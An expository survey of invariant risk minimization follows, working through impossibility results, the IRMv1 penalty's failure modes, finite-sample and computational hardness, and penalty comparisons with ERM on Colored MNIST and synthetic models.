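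Suppose that all training values of $Z_1$ lie within a distance $M$ of the origin and at least a distance $c > 0$ from the plane $\gamma \cdot z = 0$ that separates the labels, where $\gamma$ has length 1. If we add a vector $\delta$ of length at most $c/(2M)$ to $\gamma$, then $|\delta \cdot z| \le c/2$ for every training value $z$, so the tilted plane keeps every training point on the same side. Infinitely many planes could therefore have produced the same training data, and any two of them disagree somewhere. If an unseen environment puts all its probability on a point where the wrong plane disagrees with the right one, the wrong plane has an error rate of $1-q$ there, while the right one has $q$.

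For example, with $\gamma = (1, 0)$, $M = 10$ and $c = 1$, the direction $(1, 0.05)$ gives the same label as $\gamma$ on every training input but the opposite label at the unseen point $(-1, 30)$.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that every deterministic algorithm fails, including IRM, though their proof shows that an algorithm can be right for at most one of the infinitely many planes that fit the data. More environments do not help as long as the bound and the gap remain. Linear regression avoids the problem because its target gives the value of $\gamma \cdot Z_1$ up to noise, whereas a classification label gives only its sign.

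The usual remedy is to assume support overlap, meaning that any value $Z_1$ takes in an unseen environment could also occur in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) makes such an assumption about the causal features, citing the impossibility result as the reason. It adds that networks trained by gradient descent approximate many nonlinear functions badly outside their training range. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that overlap is a strong assumption and that one can sometimes reach the optimum without it. This is consistent with the theorem, which also requires the gap around the plane. If the training values of $Z_1$ instead fill a disc around the origin, leaving no gap, their labels determine the separating line exactly, and therefore the label of every point outside the disc.

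### Overlap, and the information bottleneck

Even when $Z_1$ satisfies support overlap, the spurious features can cause the same problem. If $Z_2$ is bounded in training, a classifier can give it a small weight without changing any prediction on the training data. The classifier still has the lowest possible error in every training environment, so it is a solution of both ERM and IRM. In an unseen environment with very large values of $Z_2$, the small weight reverses predictions. The table summarises the results for fully informative invariant features, with bounded training values and a gap around the separating plane. An entry of "yes" means every solution of the method has the lowest worst-case risk.

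| Unseen environments stay within the training support of | ERM and IRM | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Not even $Z_1$ | no | no |
| $Z_1$, but not $Z_2$ | no | yes |
| $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ jointly | yes | yes |

The last column refers to the remedy that Ahuja and colleagues propose, which builds on the information bottleneck principle: a representation should retain what is relevant to the target and compress everything else. Their problem is

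$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} h^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le r$$

and subject to the usual constraint that $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every training environment. Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out it is, with a little added noise so that it cannot fall without limit. Among the invariant predictors that are accurate enough, the method thus selects the one with the most compressed output.

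Besides overlap, the guarantee in the middle row requires the spurious features in training to have the form $Z_2 = A Z_1 + W$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $W$ is bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. It also requires the threshold $r$ to equal the flip rate $q$, which the user would have to know.

The form of $Z_2$ explains why the method works, if $W$ is also independent of $Z_1$. A classifier with the score $a \cdot Z_1 + b \cdot Z_2$ has the score

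$$(a + A^\top b) \cdot Z_1 + b \cdot W.$$

The classifier reaches the error rate $q$ only if this score has the right sign for every value of $W$. The score's average over $W$, which is the first term alone, then has the right sign too. Dropping the second term leaves the error rate unchanged and lowers the entropy by removing noise from the output. A classifier that uses $Z_2$ therefore cannot be a solution.

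Compression alone is not enough when a spurious feature carries extra information about the label. Suppose the label depends on whether two fair bits agree but is flipped at rate $q$, and a spurious bit copies the label with an error rate below $q$. The spurious bit predicts the label better than the two invariant bits do and has half their entropy. Its error rate varies between environments, so the invariance constraint rules it out.

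In experiments, Ahuja and colleagues penalised variance instead of entropy. In a test on coloured digits whose labels depend only on the digit, they applied the penalty to the network's last hidden layer, which worked much better than applying it to the output. ERM and IRM classified 60% and 61% of the test images correctly, and adding the variance penalty to either raised this to 72%. A network trained without the colour correlation reached 99%. On a linear test problem with three environments, the variance penalty reduced IRM's error rate from 45% to zero, but with six environments it only reduced it from 46% to 43%. ERM with the variance penalty had an error rate near zero in both cases, so IRM may have failed because the two penalties combine badly or because of how Ahuja and colleagues tuned them.

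### If the label is certain, the constraint excludes no predictor

Condition (v), that at least two labels are possible at every $x_1$, fails if $X_1$ determines the label completely, as in the linear model with $q = 0$. A spurious feature then adds no information about the label, so the conditional distribution of $Y$ given the whole input is the same in every environment of the fixed-conditional domain set, and the full input is itself an invariant representation. If the feature space is large enough to hold the full input, the bi-level problem allows every continuous predictor and becomes the same problem as ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes between environments. IRM and ERM then have the same solution in the limit of unlimited data.

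Covering all values of $X_1$ in training is also no longer enough. The predictor can now depend on $X_2$, and the training risk determines the predictor's values only on the joint support of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

An extreme case shows that one cannot simply drop condition (v). Suppose only label 1 ever occurs, although the predictor may also give probability to label 0. Every representation is then invariant in every environment, so condition (i) holds. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian and $X_2$ zero in training, and let the predictor give label 1 the probability $1/(1+x_2^2)$. This predictor has zero loss in training. If $X_2$ is 10 in an unseen environment, its cross-entropy is $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$, and the loss grows without limit as $X_2$ grows. A predictor that always gives label 1 probability 1 has zero loss in every environment.

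Toyota and Fukumizu expect condition (v) to hold when the classes are finely subdivided and hard to tell apart. The condition is doubtful for clear photographs of cows and camels, the example that motivated IRM. A few random labelling mistakes would satisfy it without making the constraint more useful. If the mistakes are unrelated to the background in every training environment, the full input remains training-invariant, and condition (i) fails instead because the mistakes could depend on the background in other environments. The constraint can reject the background only if the background carries information about the label that the animal's shape doesn't provide, and this information differs between training environments.

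### How many dimensions are enough

As printed, the theorem requires $d_{\mathcal H} > d_1$, but its proof also works for $d_{\mathcal H} = d_1$.

Far fewer dimensions are often enough. Suppose that $Y = g(X_1) + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is a continuous, real-valued function and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ never depends on $X_1$. Given $g(X_1)$, the target $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, so $g(X_1)$ is a one-dimensional invariant representation, even if $X_1$ has a hundred dimensions. It also determines the best prediction. The rest of the proof does not use the dimension, so the guarantee holds with $d_{\mathcal H} = 1$ if the other conditions are met.

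The noise must be fixed because Toyota and Fukumizu use distribution invariance. If the variance of $\varepsilon$ depends on another function $s(X_1)$, the distribution of $Y$ given $g(X_1)$ can change when the distribution of $s(X_1)$ changes, so a representation needs to keep both $g$ and $s$.

For classification, the label probabilities can serve as the representation. With $k$ labels this takes $k-1$ dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1. If a solution predicts label 1 with probability $p$, then among the inputs with that prediction, label 1 has frequency $p$ in every training environment. The output of any solution is therefore a training-invariant representation, so with two labels the exact problem has the same solutions for every $d_{\mathcal H} \ge 1$. In regression under mean invariance, the solutions are also the same for every feature space with at least as many dimensions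 as the target.

### What too small a space does

The requirement $d_{\mathcal H} \ge d_1$ still cannot be weakened if it is to cover every target. Let $X_1$ be a point in the plane, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus two-dimensional noise with a fixed distribution, and let $d_{\mathcal H} = 1$. A representation that is invariant everywhere must be a continuous function $\Psi$ of $X_1$. On any circle around the origin, $\Psi(x) - \Psi(-x)$ reverses its sign over half a turn, so $\Psi(a) = \Psi(-a)$ for some point $a \neq 0$.

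The feature has the same value in the environment that fixes $X_1$ at $a$ as in the one that fixes it at $-a$, but $Y$ has a different mean, so $\Psi$ is not invariant. No one-dimensional representation is invariant everywhere. Under condition (i), none is training-invariant either, so the bi-level problem has no feasible solution and the guarantee is vacuously true. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends the argument to any number of coordinates.

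Without condition (i), a feature space that is too small can produce a bad predictor. Suppose the two coordinates of $X_1$ are independent standard normal variables in every training environment, $X_2$ is unrelated noise, and the representation must be linear and one-dimensional. One of the solutions then keeps only the first coordinate. Its predictor always gives the second coordinate as 0, which adds 1 to the lowest possible training risk. If the second coordinate is 1,000 in an unseen environment, this adds a million to the risk there.

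### What a larger space costs

Toyota and Fukumizu advise choosing a large feature-space dimension $d_{\mathcal H}$, since the user sets it by hand. A larger $d_{\mathcal H}$ makes condition (iii) easier to satisfy, but it never helps with condition (i). If a representation is invariant in training but not everywhere, it remains so after we add a coordinate that is always zero. So if condition (i) fails for one value of $d_{\mathcal H}$, it fails for every larger value.

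A larger space can also make new spurious predictors available. Suppose that $X_1$ is a single number unrelated to $Y$, and that the spurious features are $U$ and $V$, with $V$ between 0 and 1. Given $V$, let $U$ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1 - V^2$, and let

$$Y = U + V\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent standard normal noise. Whatever the distribution of $V$, the target $Y$ is standard normal, so every such environment belongs to the same fixed-conditional domain set. In one training environment $V$ is uniform, and in the other it has density $2v$.

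| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $Y$ given $U = 0$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Variance of $Y$ given $U = 0$ and $V = v$ | $v^2$ | $v^2$ |
| Error of the predictor $U$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Error of the constant 0 | 1 | 1 |

The feature $U$ alone fails distribution invariance, because the variance of $Y$ given $U$ differs between the environments. The pair $(U, V)$ has distribution invariance in training. With $d_{\mathcal H} = 2$, the bi-level problem therefore returns the predictor $U$, whose error has no upper limit in environments that fix $U$ at a large constant. With $d_{\mathcal H} = 1$ it cannot return this predictor, because a continuous one-dimensional feature that determines $U$ has no room left for $V$. Here $d_1 = 1$, so two dimensions satisfy even the strict inequality in the printed theorem. (Mean invariance would have allowed $U$ in one dimension already.)

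The advice to choose a large feature space is thus safe only if condition (i) holds for that space. The advice does not follow from the linear theorem of 2019, in which representations of higher rank need fewer training environments, because rank and dimension are different quantities. The dimension $d_{\mathcal H}$ is the number of coordinates that a representation may use, while the rank $r$ of a linear representation is the number of independent directions that it keeps. A larger feature space permits a higher rank but does not enforce it, so a solution of the bi-level problem can still have rank 1.

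## Does the procedure used in practice solve the bi-level problem?

The theorems so far describe exact solutions of the bi-level problem, but in practice people train with IRMv1, the approximation that Arjovsky and colleagues derived from it. IRMv1 gives a finite weight to its penalty, which measures violations of a weaker condition than the original constraint. Training also uses finite samples and optimisers that can stop at a local minimum. Each of these differences can lead to a different predictor from the one in the theorems.

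### From a constraint to a penalty

The first step in deriving IRMv1 is to move the constraint into the objective:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e),$$

where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal on $\Phi$ in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For the squared loss and a linear $w$, the obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best weights in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use the three-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, to show that this choice fails.

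Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the weights $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction is $X_1$ for any $c$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared distance is $0.826\,(1 + 1/c^2)$ for $c \neq 0$ and zero for $c = 0$. It is 83 at $c = 0.1$ but only 0.83 at $c = 10$. An optimiser that starts at a nonzero $c$ will therefore increase $c$ and move away from the invariant representation. (The paper says that this penalty approaches zero as $c$ grows, but by the formula it approaches 0.83.)

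Their solution is to measure how much $w$ violates the normal equations of least squares:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)Y] \big\rVert^2.$$

This is also zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, but it involves no matrix inverse. In the example it equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c = 0$.

A second problem is that one can multiply $\Phi$ by a small number and divide $w$ by the same number. The predictions stay the same, but $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ shrinks towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ and optimise only $\Phi$. They prove that for linear predictors nothing is lost if $w$ is a single number. A linear predictor $v \cdot X$ comes from some linear representation with a simultaneously optimal linear $w$ if and only if

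$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every training environment,}$$

which means that rescaling the predictor cannot lower its risk in any of them. So $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself, with $w$ fixed at 1. Applying the same test to any convex loss and any nonlinear $\Phi$ gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2.$$

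For the mean squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)]$. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM.

### What a finite penalty leaves behind

In the three-variable example, the exact solution is $X_1$, but IRMv1 does not return it for any finite $\lambda$. At $X_1$, the penalty and its derivatives are zero, while the summed training risk falls at a rate of 60 per unit of weight on $X_2$. A small enough weight on $X_2$ therefore lowers the penalised risk for any finite $\lambda$. No other predictor that ignores $X_2$ minimises the penalised risk either, by the same calculation.

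The table gives the linear minimisers for the two training environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.026 |

For large $\lambda$, the weight $a_2$ on $X_2$ shrinks like $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold requires making $\lambda$ a thousand times as large. The decline is slow because the weight on $X_1$ can adjust to cancel most of the penalty, leaving about $0.8\,\lambda a_2^4$, which is tiny when $a_2$ is small.

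Because interventions can set $X_2$ to any constant, the worst-case risk of the IRMv1 solution is infinite for every finite $\lambda$, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. If $X_2$ stays within known bounds, a small weight on it adds little risk, so a large $\lambda$ may be good enough.

### One equation per environment

As $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 approaches a problem in which the gradient must be exactly zero in every training environment. This problem, the relaxation, still differs from the exact bi-level problem. For the squared loss, a predictor $f$ satisfies the exact constraint if

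$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X) = p] = p \quad \text{for every prediction } p \text{ that occurs in } e,$$

and satisfies the relaxed constraint if

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)\big] = 0.$$

The exact constraint requires the average error to be zero at each predicted value, which statisticians call calibration. The relaxed constraint requires only one weighted average of the errors to be zero, so a predictor can be too high for some inputs and too low for others as long as the weighted errors cancel. They differ because the exact constraint compares $w$ with every function of the representation, while the relaxed constraint compares it only with multiples of the same prediction.

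Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor that satisfies the exact constraint also satisfies the relaxed one. They also show that a linear $w$ on a higher-dimensional representation admits the same predictors as a $w$ that is a single number. Adding dimensions therefore doesn't make the relaxed constraint match the exact one unless $w$ is nonlinear.

Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that the linear test is weaker. For example, a representation that sends every input to 0 passes it even if the mean of $Y$ is not 0, when always predicting that mean would be better. They expected the risk term to eliminate such predictors, but left open whether the penalty and the risk term together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

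### A failure with two bits

Kamath and colleagues found one in the two-bit model. They set the digit's error rate $\alpha$ to 0.1 and trained on two environments where the colour's error rate $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.25, so the digit is the more accurate feature in both. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | Both bits $+1$ | Digit $+1$, colour $-1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
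|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxation | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The relaxation relies on the colour more than ERM does, and performs worse than ERM when the colour reverses. (The 0.28 for ERM appears to be a slip, since the listed predictions give 0.30 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.28 at $\beta = 0.8$. The ranking is the same either way.) Except for the constant predictor, the sign of each prediction still follows the digit, so the first three predictors have the same 10% error rate but differ in confidence.

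The relaxed predictor passes the gradient test because its errors cancel:

| Input | Prediction | Mean of $Y$ at $\beta = 0.2$ | Mean of $Y$ at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits $+1$ | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Digit $+1$, colour $-1$ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor's output is slightly too high when the bits agree, which is often, and much too low when they disagree, which is less often. The weighted sum of these errors is zero in both environments. The predictor still violates the exact constraint because the mean of $Y$ at a given prediction differs between the environments.

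Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, worked out when such solutions exist. Write the predictor as $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$, and let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$ be the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. The relaxed constraint is

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a b = w_1 a + w_2 b.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is 0 or $a$, which gives the constant 0 and the invariant predictor. Otherwise

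$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These two extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, that is, if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST test has $\alpha = 0.25$, so the relaxation and the exact problem have the same solution there. Their solutions would have differed if the labels had been clean enough to bring $\alpha$ below about 0.146.

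The failure seen with the squared loss also occurs with the logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077. For example, when $\alpha = 0.05$ and the training values of $\beta$ are 0.1 and 0.2, exact IRM gives the label that matches the digit a probability of 0.95. The relaxation gives it 0.99 if the colour agrees and 0.71 if it doesn't.

### What more environments repair

Adding more environments of this kind does not remove the extra solutions. For a fixed predictor, the gradient is a linear function of $\beta$ plus a constant, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta$, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues conclude that two environments determine the set of admissible predictors, for both the relaxation and the exact problem. The linear theorem of 2019 does not apply, because it requires environments in general position, and environments that differ only in $\beta$ never are,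 however many there are.

But adding environments can change which admissible predictor has the lowest training risk. If every training value of $\beta$ is below 0.28, the relaxation still uses the colour. Adding an environment with $\beta = 0.8$ to the original two raises the average $\beta$ to 0.42, and the predictor that uses the digit then has the lowest risk. Kamath and colleagues report that the relaxation selects the digit when the average is between 0.29 and 0.71, but they consider only predictors that give opposite inputs opposite predictions. Without this restriction, a direct calculation gives a narrower range, from 0.325 to 0.675.

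Increasing $\lambda$ to enforce invariance more strictly makes the predictor depend more on the spurious feature, colour, here. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves continuously from the ERM predictor to the relaxed one, and the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, with 100 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. With the original noise rate, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two losses were about equal, so IRMv1 did not show the full disadvantage that the exact calculation predicts. The disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed the digit and the colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model.

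### Exact agreement in finite samples

All these calculations use the true distributions. Kamath and colleagues show that sampling noise can rule out every useful predictor. They take three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the relaxation correctly selects the digit. They then imitate sampling noise by changing $(\alpha, \beta)$ slightly to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$. The relaxation now returns the constant 0, because no other predictor satisfies all three equations.

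These are small changes. With 7,500 observations from an environment, the standard error of an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.25 is already 0.005.

IRMv1 tolerates some noise because it only penalises violations of the invariance constraint. In the perturbed environments, the predictor $0.5\,X_1$ has a lower penalised risk than the constant 0 when $\lambda$ is below about 7,300. More generally, with $n$ observations from each environment, the squared gradient of $0.5\,X_1$ averages $0.1875/n$ even though the true gradient is zero. The loss of $0.5\,X_1$ is 0.125 lower than that of the constant, so on average the penalty outweighs this advantage once $\lambda$ exceeds $2n/3$.

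$\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough for the penalty to approximate the constraint, but not so large that sampling noise eliminates every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues suggest letting $\lambda$ grow with the sample size at an appropriate rate. In this example it would have to grow more slowly than $n$. The original experiments drew $\lambda$ at random between 100 and a million.

Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared gradient by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches of data. For a fixed predictor and independent batches, this removes the upward bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Kamath and colleagues instead propose relaxing the exact constraint, so that the risk of $w$ only has to be within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest risk in each environment. In 2021 they called implementing this in practice an open challenge.

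### Networks that fit every training label

With continuous inputs, exact invariance is too easy to satisfy in a sample. No two observations have the same input, so the full input is trivially invariant. A flexible enough $w$ can then reproduce every training label, noise included, which satisfies the constraint with zero training risk. The empirical bi-level problem therefore has the same solutions as ERM, namely all functions that pass through the training data.

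The IRMv1 penalty also disappears. If $f(x) = y$ for every training example, each term in the average of $(f(x) - y)f(x)$ is zero, so the gradient is zero in every environment. Changing $\lambda$ therefore cannot favour a network that used the digit over one that memorised the labels using the colour. With the logistic loss, the gradient is never exactly zero, but it becomes negligible as the network grows more confident. A correctly classified example with a score of 10 contributes about 0.0005.

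The IRMv1 penalty is zero for every predictor with zero training loss. This affects large networks most, since they can often fit every label. The networks in the original Colored MNIST experiments trained for only 501 steps with a penalty on the size of the weights, both of which can stop a network from memorising noisy labels. Any benefit of IRMv1 therefore also depends on the short training and the weight penalty.

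### Does IRM need more data than ERM?

In their 2020 comparison of the two methods, Ahuja and colleagues derived sample sizes for a version of the relaxation that minimises the training risk among predictors whose average squared gradient is at most $\epsilon$. They assume a finite set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors, a loss of at most $L$ and a gradient of the loss of at most $L'$. The guarantees hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

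How the methods compare depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes, both methods converge to the right predictor. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk, it is enough for ERM to have

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

observations, and for IRM to have

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

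With a million candidate predictors, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these come to 1.40 million samples for ERM and 1.46 million for IRM. The constraint therefore requires only slightly more samples here, but it brings no benefit.

The situation changes if some inputs are effects of $Y$ or share a hidden cause with it. In the linear models of Ahuja and colleagues, ERM then converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features, so more data cannot correct it. For IRM,

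$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

observations are enough to bring the coefficients within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal ones. With the same numbers as before, that is 2.8 million observations for a distance of 0.1. A distance of 0.01 would take 28 billion, since the required sample grows with the fourth power of the precision. These are upper bounds that hold for every distribution satisfying the assumptions, and the actual requirement may be far lower.

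The assumptions are strong. The training environments must satisfy a quantitative version of general position for representations of rank 1. For polynomial models of degree $p$ with $n$ inputs, the number of environments has to grow like $n^p$, so a quadratic model with ten inputs needs on the order of a hundred. The candidate predictors must also be bounded away from zero, since the zero predictor always satisfies the gradient condition. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the proof for linear models in an earlier version of the paper. The current version corrects the proof and keeps the main conclusions.

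The paper also has a more general bound that does not assume linear models. The sample size in that bound grows with $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's true penalty and the threshold $\epsilon$. Excluding a spurious predictor whose penalty is just above the threshold therefore takes a lot of data.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. Under covariate shift, IRM and ERM performed about equally well. In the other three versions, IRM did better at every sample size. But when the colour was related to the label through a hidden cause, IRM misclassified 45% of the test images, hardly better than guessing, while ERM misclassified 70%.

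### Searching for the optimum

The exact bi-level problem can be hard to solve even when the true distributions are known. With finitely many inputs, solving it means sorting them into groups so that the mean of $Y$ in each group is the same in every environment. This can be as hard as the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. No known algorithm solves every instance of the partition problem in time polynomial in the length of the list and the number of digits.

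Suppose the numbers add up to $2T$. The reduction creates one input for each number, with a score equal to that number, and two special inputs with a score of $-T$ each. All inputs are equally likely in each of the two training environments. In the first environment, the probability of label 1 at an input is a base rate plus a small constant times the input's score. In the second, it is the base rate minus the same amount. The base rate is 0.6 for one special input, 0.4 for the other, and 0.5 for all the rest.

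A group has the same label frequency in both environments exactly when its scores add up to zero. Such a group consists of either every input or one special input and numbers that add up to $T$. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, one group has the scores 3, 5 and $-8$, and the other has 8 and $-8$. If the numbers cannot be split evenly, the only admissible representation puts all inputs together, and the best prediction is 0.5 for everything. If they can be split evenly, the two groups have different label frequencies, so the bi-level optimum has a lower risk. An algorithm that quickly solved every bi-level problem of this kind would therefore also quickly solve the partition problem, so the bi-level problem is NP-hard.

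This result holds for two environments and a binary label, so it covers both definitions of invariance. But it is a worst-case result about exact solutions. The partition problem is easy when the numbers are small, and the hard instances need probabilities specified to far more digits than any data set could supply. The result therefore does not show that good approximate solutions are hard to find in typical cases.

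IRMv1 replaces the search over groups with gradient descent on a smooth but generally non-convex objective. For linear predictors and the squared loss, Arjovsky and colleagues note that each environment's gradient condition defines an ellipsoid. The intersection of these ellipsoids can have several separate parts, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result can depend on where training starts. Kamath and colleagues found that typical optimisers sometimes ended in local minima even in the two-bit model, so they calculated all the stationary points instead.

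A model that sees only the colour illustrates the problem. Let the prediction be $kX_2$, with $\beta$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in training. The penalised risk is

$$1 - 1.4k + k^2 + \lambda k^2\big[(k - 0.8)^2 + (k - 0.6)^2\big].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the minimum is at $k = 0.7$. Since the colour's relation to the label varies, the penalty should push $k$ to zero. For large $\lambda$ the global minimum is close to $k = 0$, but for every $\lambda$ there is also a local minimum between 0.685 and 0.7. If training starts with a small penalty and increases it later, gradient descent with small steps can settle near 0.7 and stay there. The original experiments used such a schedule, with $\lambda = 1$ for the first 50 to 250 steps. A model that also takes the digit as input may be able to leave this local minimum by shifting weight to the digit.

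### Which solutions the penalties select

In the colour-only model, the global minimum is near $k = 0.69$ up to $\lambda \approx 50$, then drops abruptly to about $k = 0.01$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, predict sharp drops of this kind for IRM and explain why other invariance penalties behave differently.

Wang and colleagues take their method from Landau theory in physics, which describes phase transitions such as the onset of magnetism by expanding a system's energy in powers of a quantity that is small near the transition. They expand the training objective in the same way around the point where the model ignores a feature. In their simplest model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two parameters, $k = u\theta$, as in a network with two linear layers. The lowest power of these parameters in a penalty determines how the penalty acts on a weakly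 used feature.

Let $s$ be the strength of the feature's relation to the target, $\mu$ the weight decay, $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment, and $m$ the curvature of the loss. A penalty that is quadratic in the parameters leads to the coefficient

$$|k| = \frac{\max\big(0,\ |s| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda\gamma)}\,\big)}{m},$$

which is exactly zero once $\lambda$ reaches $(s^2/\mu - \mu)/\gamma$. A quartic penalty leads to

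$$|k| = \frac{\max(0,\ |s| - \mu)}{m + \lambda\gamma},$$

which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero if it was positive to begin with. For example, with $s = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = m = 1$, both coefficients start at 0.4. The quadratic penalty removes the feature completely at $\lambda = 2.4$, whereas the quartic one still leaves 0.004 at $\lambda = 100$.

In their classification, methods that match the average features across environments have a quadratic penalty, while the IRM penalty has a quartic leading term, followed by a negative term of order six and a positive one of order eight. The colour-only model shows the same pattern. Its penalty for one environment with correlation $b$ is $k^2(k-b)^2 = b^2k^2 - 2bk^3 + k^4$, and because $k$ is a product of two parameters, the three terms have orders four, six and eight in those parameters. The negative term lowers the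 penalty near $k = b$, so the model can keep using a spurious feature there until $\lambda$ is large. The quartic leading term also fits the three-variable example, where some weight on $X_2$ remained at every finite $\lambda$, although that weight declined more slowly than this formula predicts because $X_1$ could compensate.

A quadratic penalty is not automatically better, because it can also remove a stable feature. It keeps that feature only if the threshold for the spurious feature is lower. Each feature's threshold depends on how strongly the feature relates to the target compared with how much it varies between environments. If the stable feature's distribution changes a lot, as that of $X_1$ may in the fixed-conditional domain set, a penalty that matches feature distributions can remove the stable feature first. Wang and colleagues also note that finitely many training environments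 do not in general determine the true sensitivities.

As the theory predicts, IRM's use of the spurious feature in the experiments did not always fall as the penalty increased. The main patterns for the different penalties also appeared in small nonlinear networks, though at different values of $\lambda$. With 256 training examples per environment, the penalties started to damage stable features earlier than with 8,192. The formulas are exact only for the simplest model with the two basic penalties. For IRM, they describe behaviour near the point where the model ignores the spurious feature, and they do not bound the worst-case risk.

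### Comparisons with ERM

Broader benchmark results have been less favourable to IRM than the synthetic tests designed for it. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that ERM with current networks and data augmentation was state of the art in generalising to new environments. Part of the difference may come from tuning. In the original Colored MNIST experiments, IRMv1's hyperparameters were chosen using accuracy on the test environment, which is not available in real applications. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with the squared loss and selected the model by its training objective instead, the IRMv1 network had a higher test loss than always predicting 0. In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran tests with one stable and one spurious feature, and performance in new environments improved only when a penalty suppressed the spurious feature without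 damaging the stable one. Their experiments used constructed data, including a task based on MNIST, so they do not settle how IRM compares with ERM on natural data.
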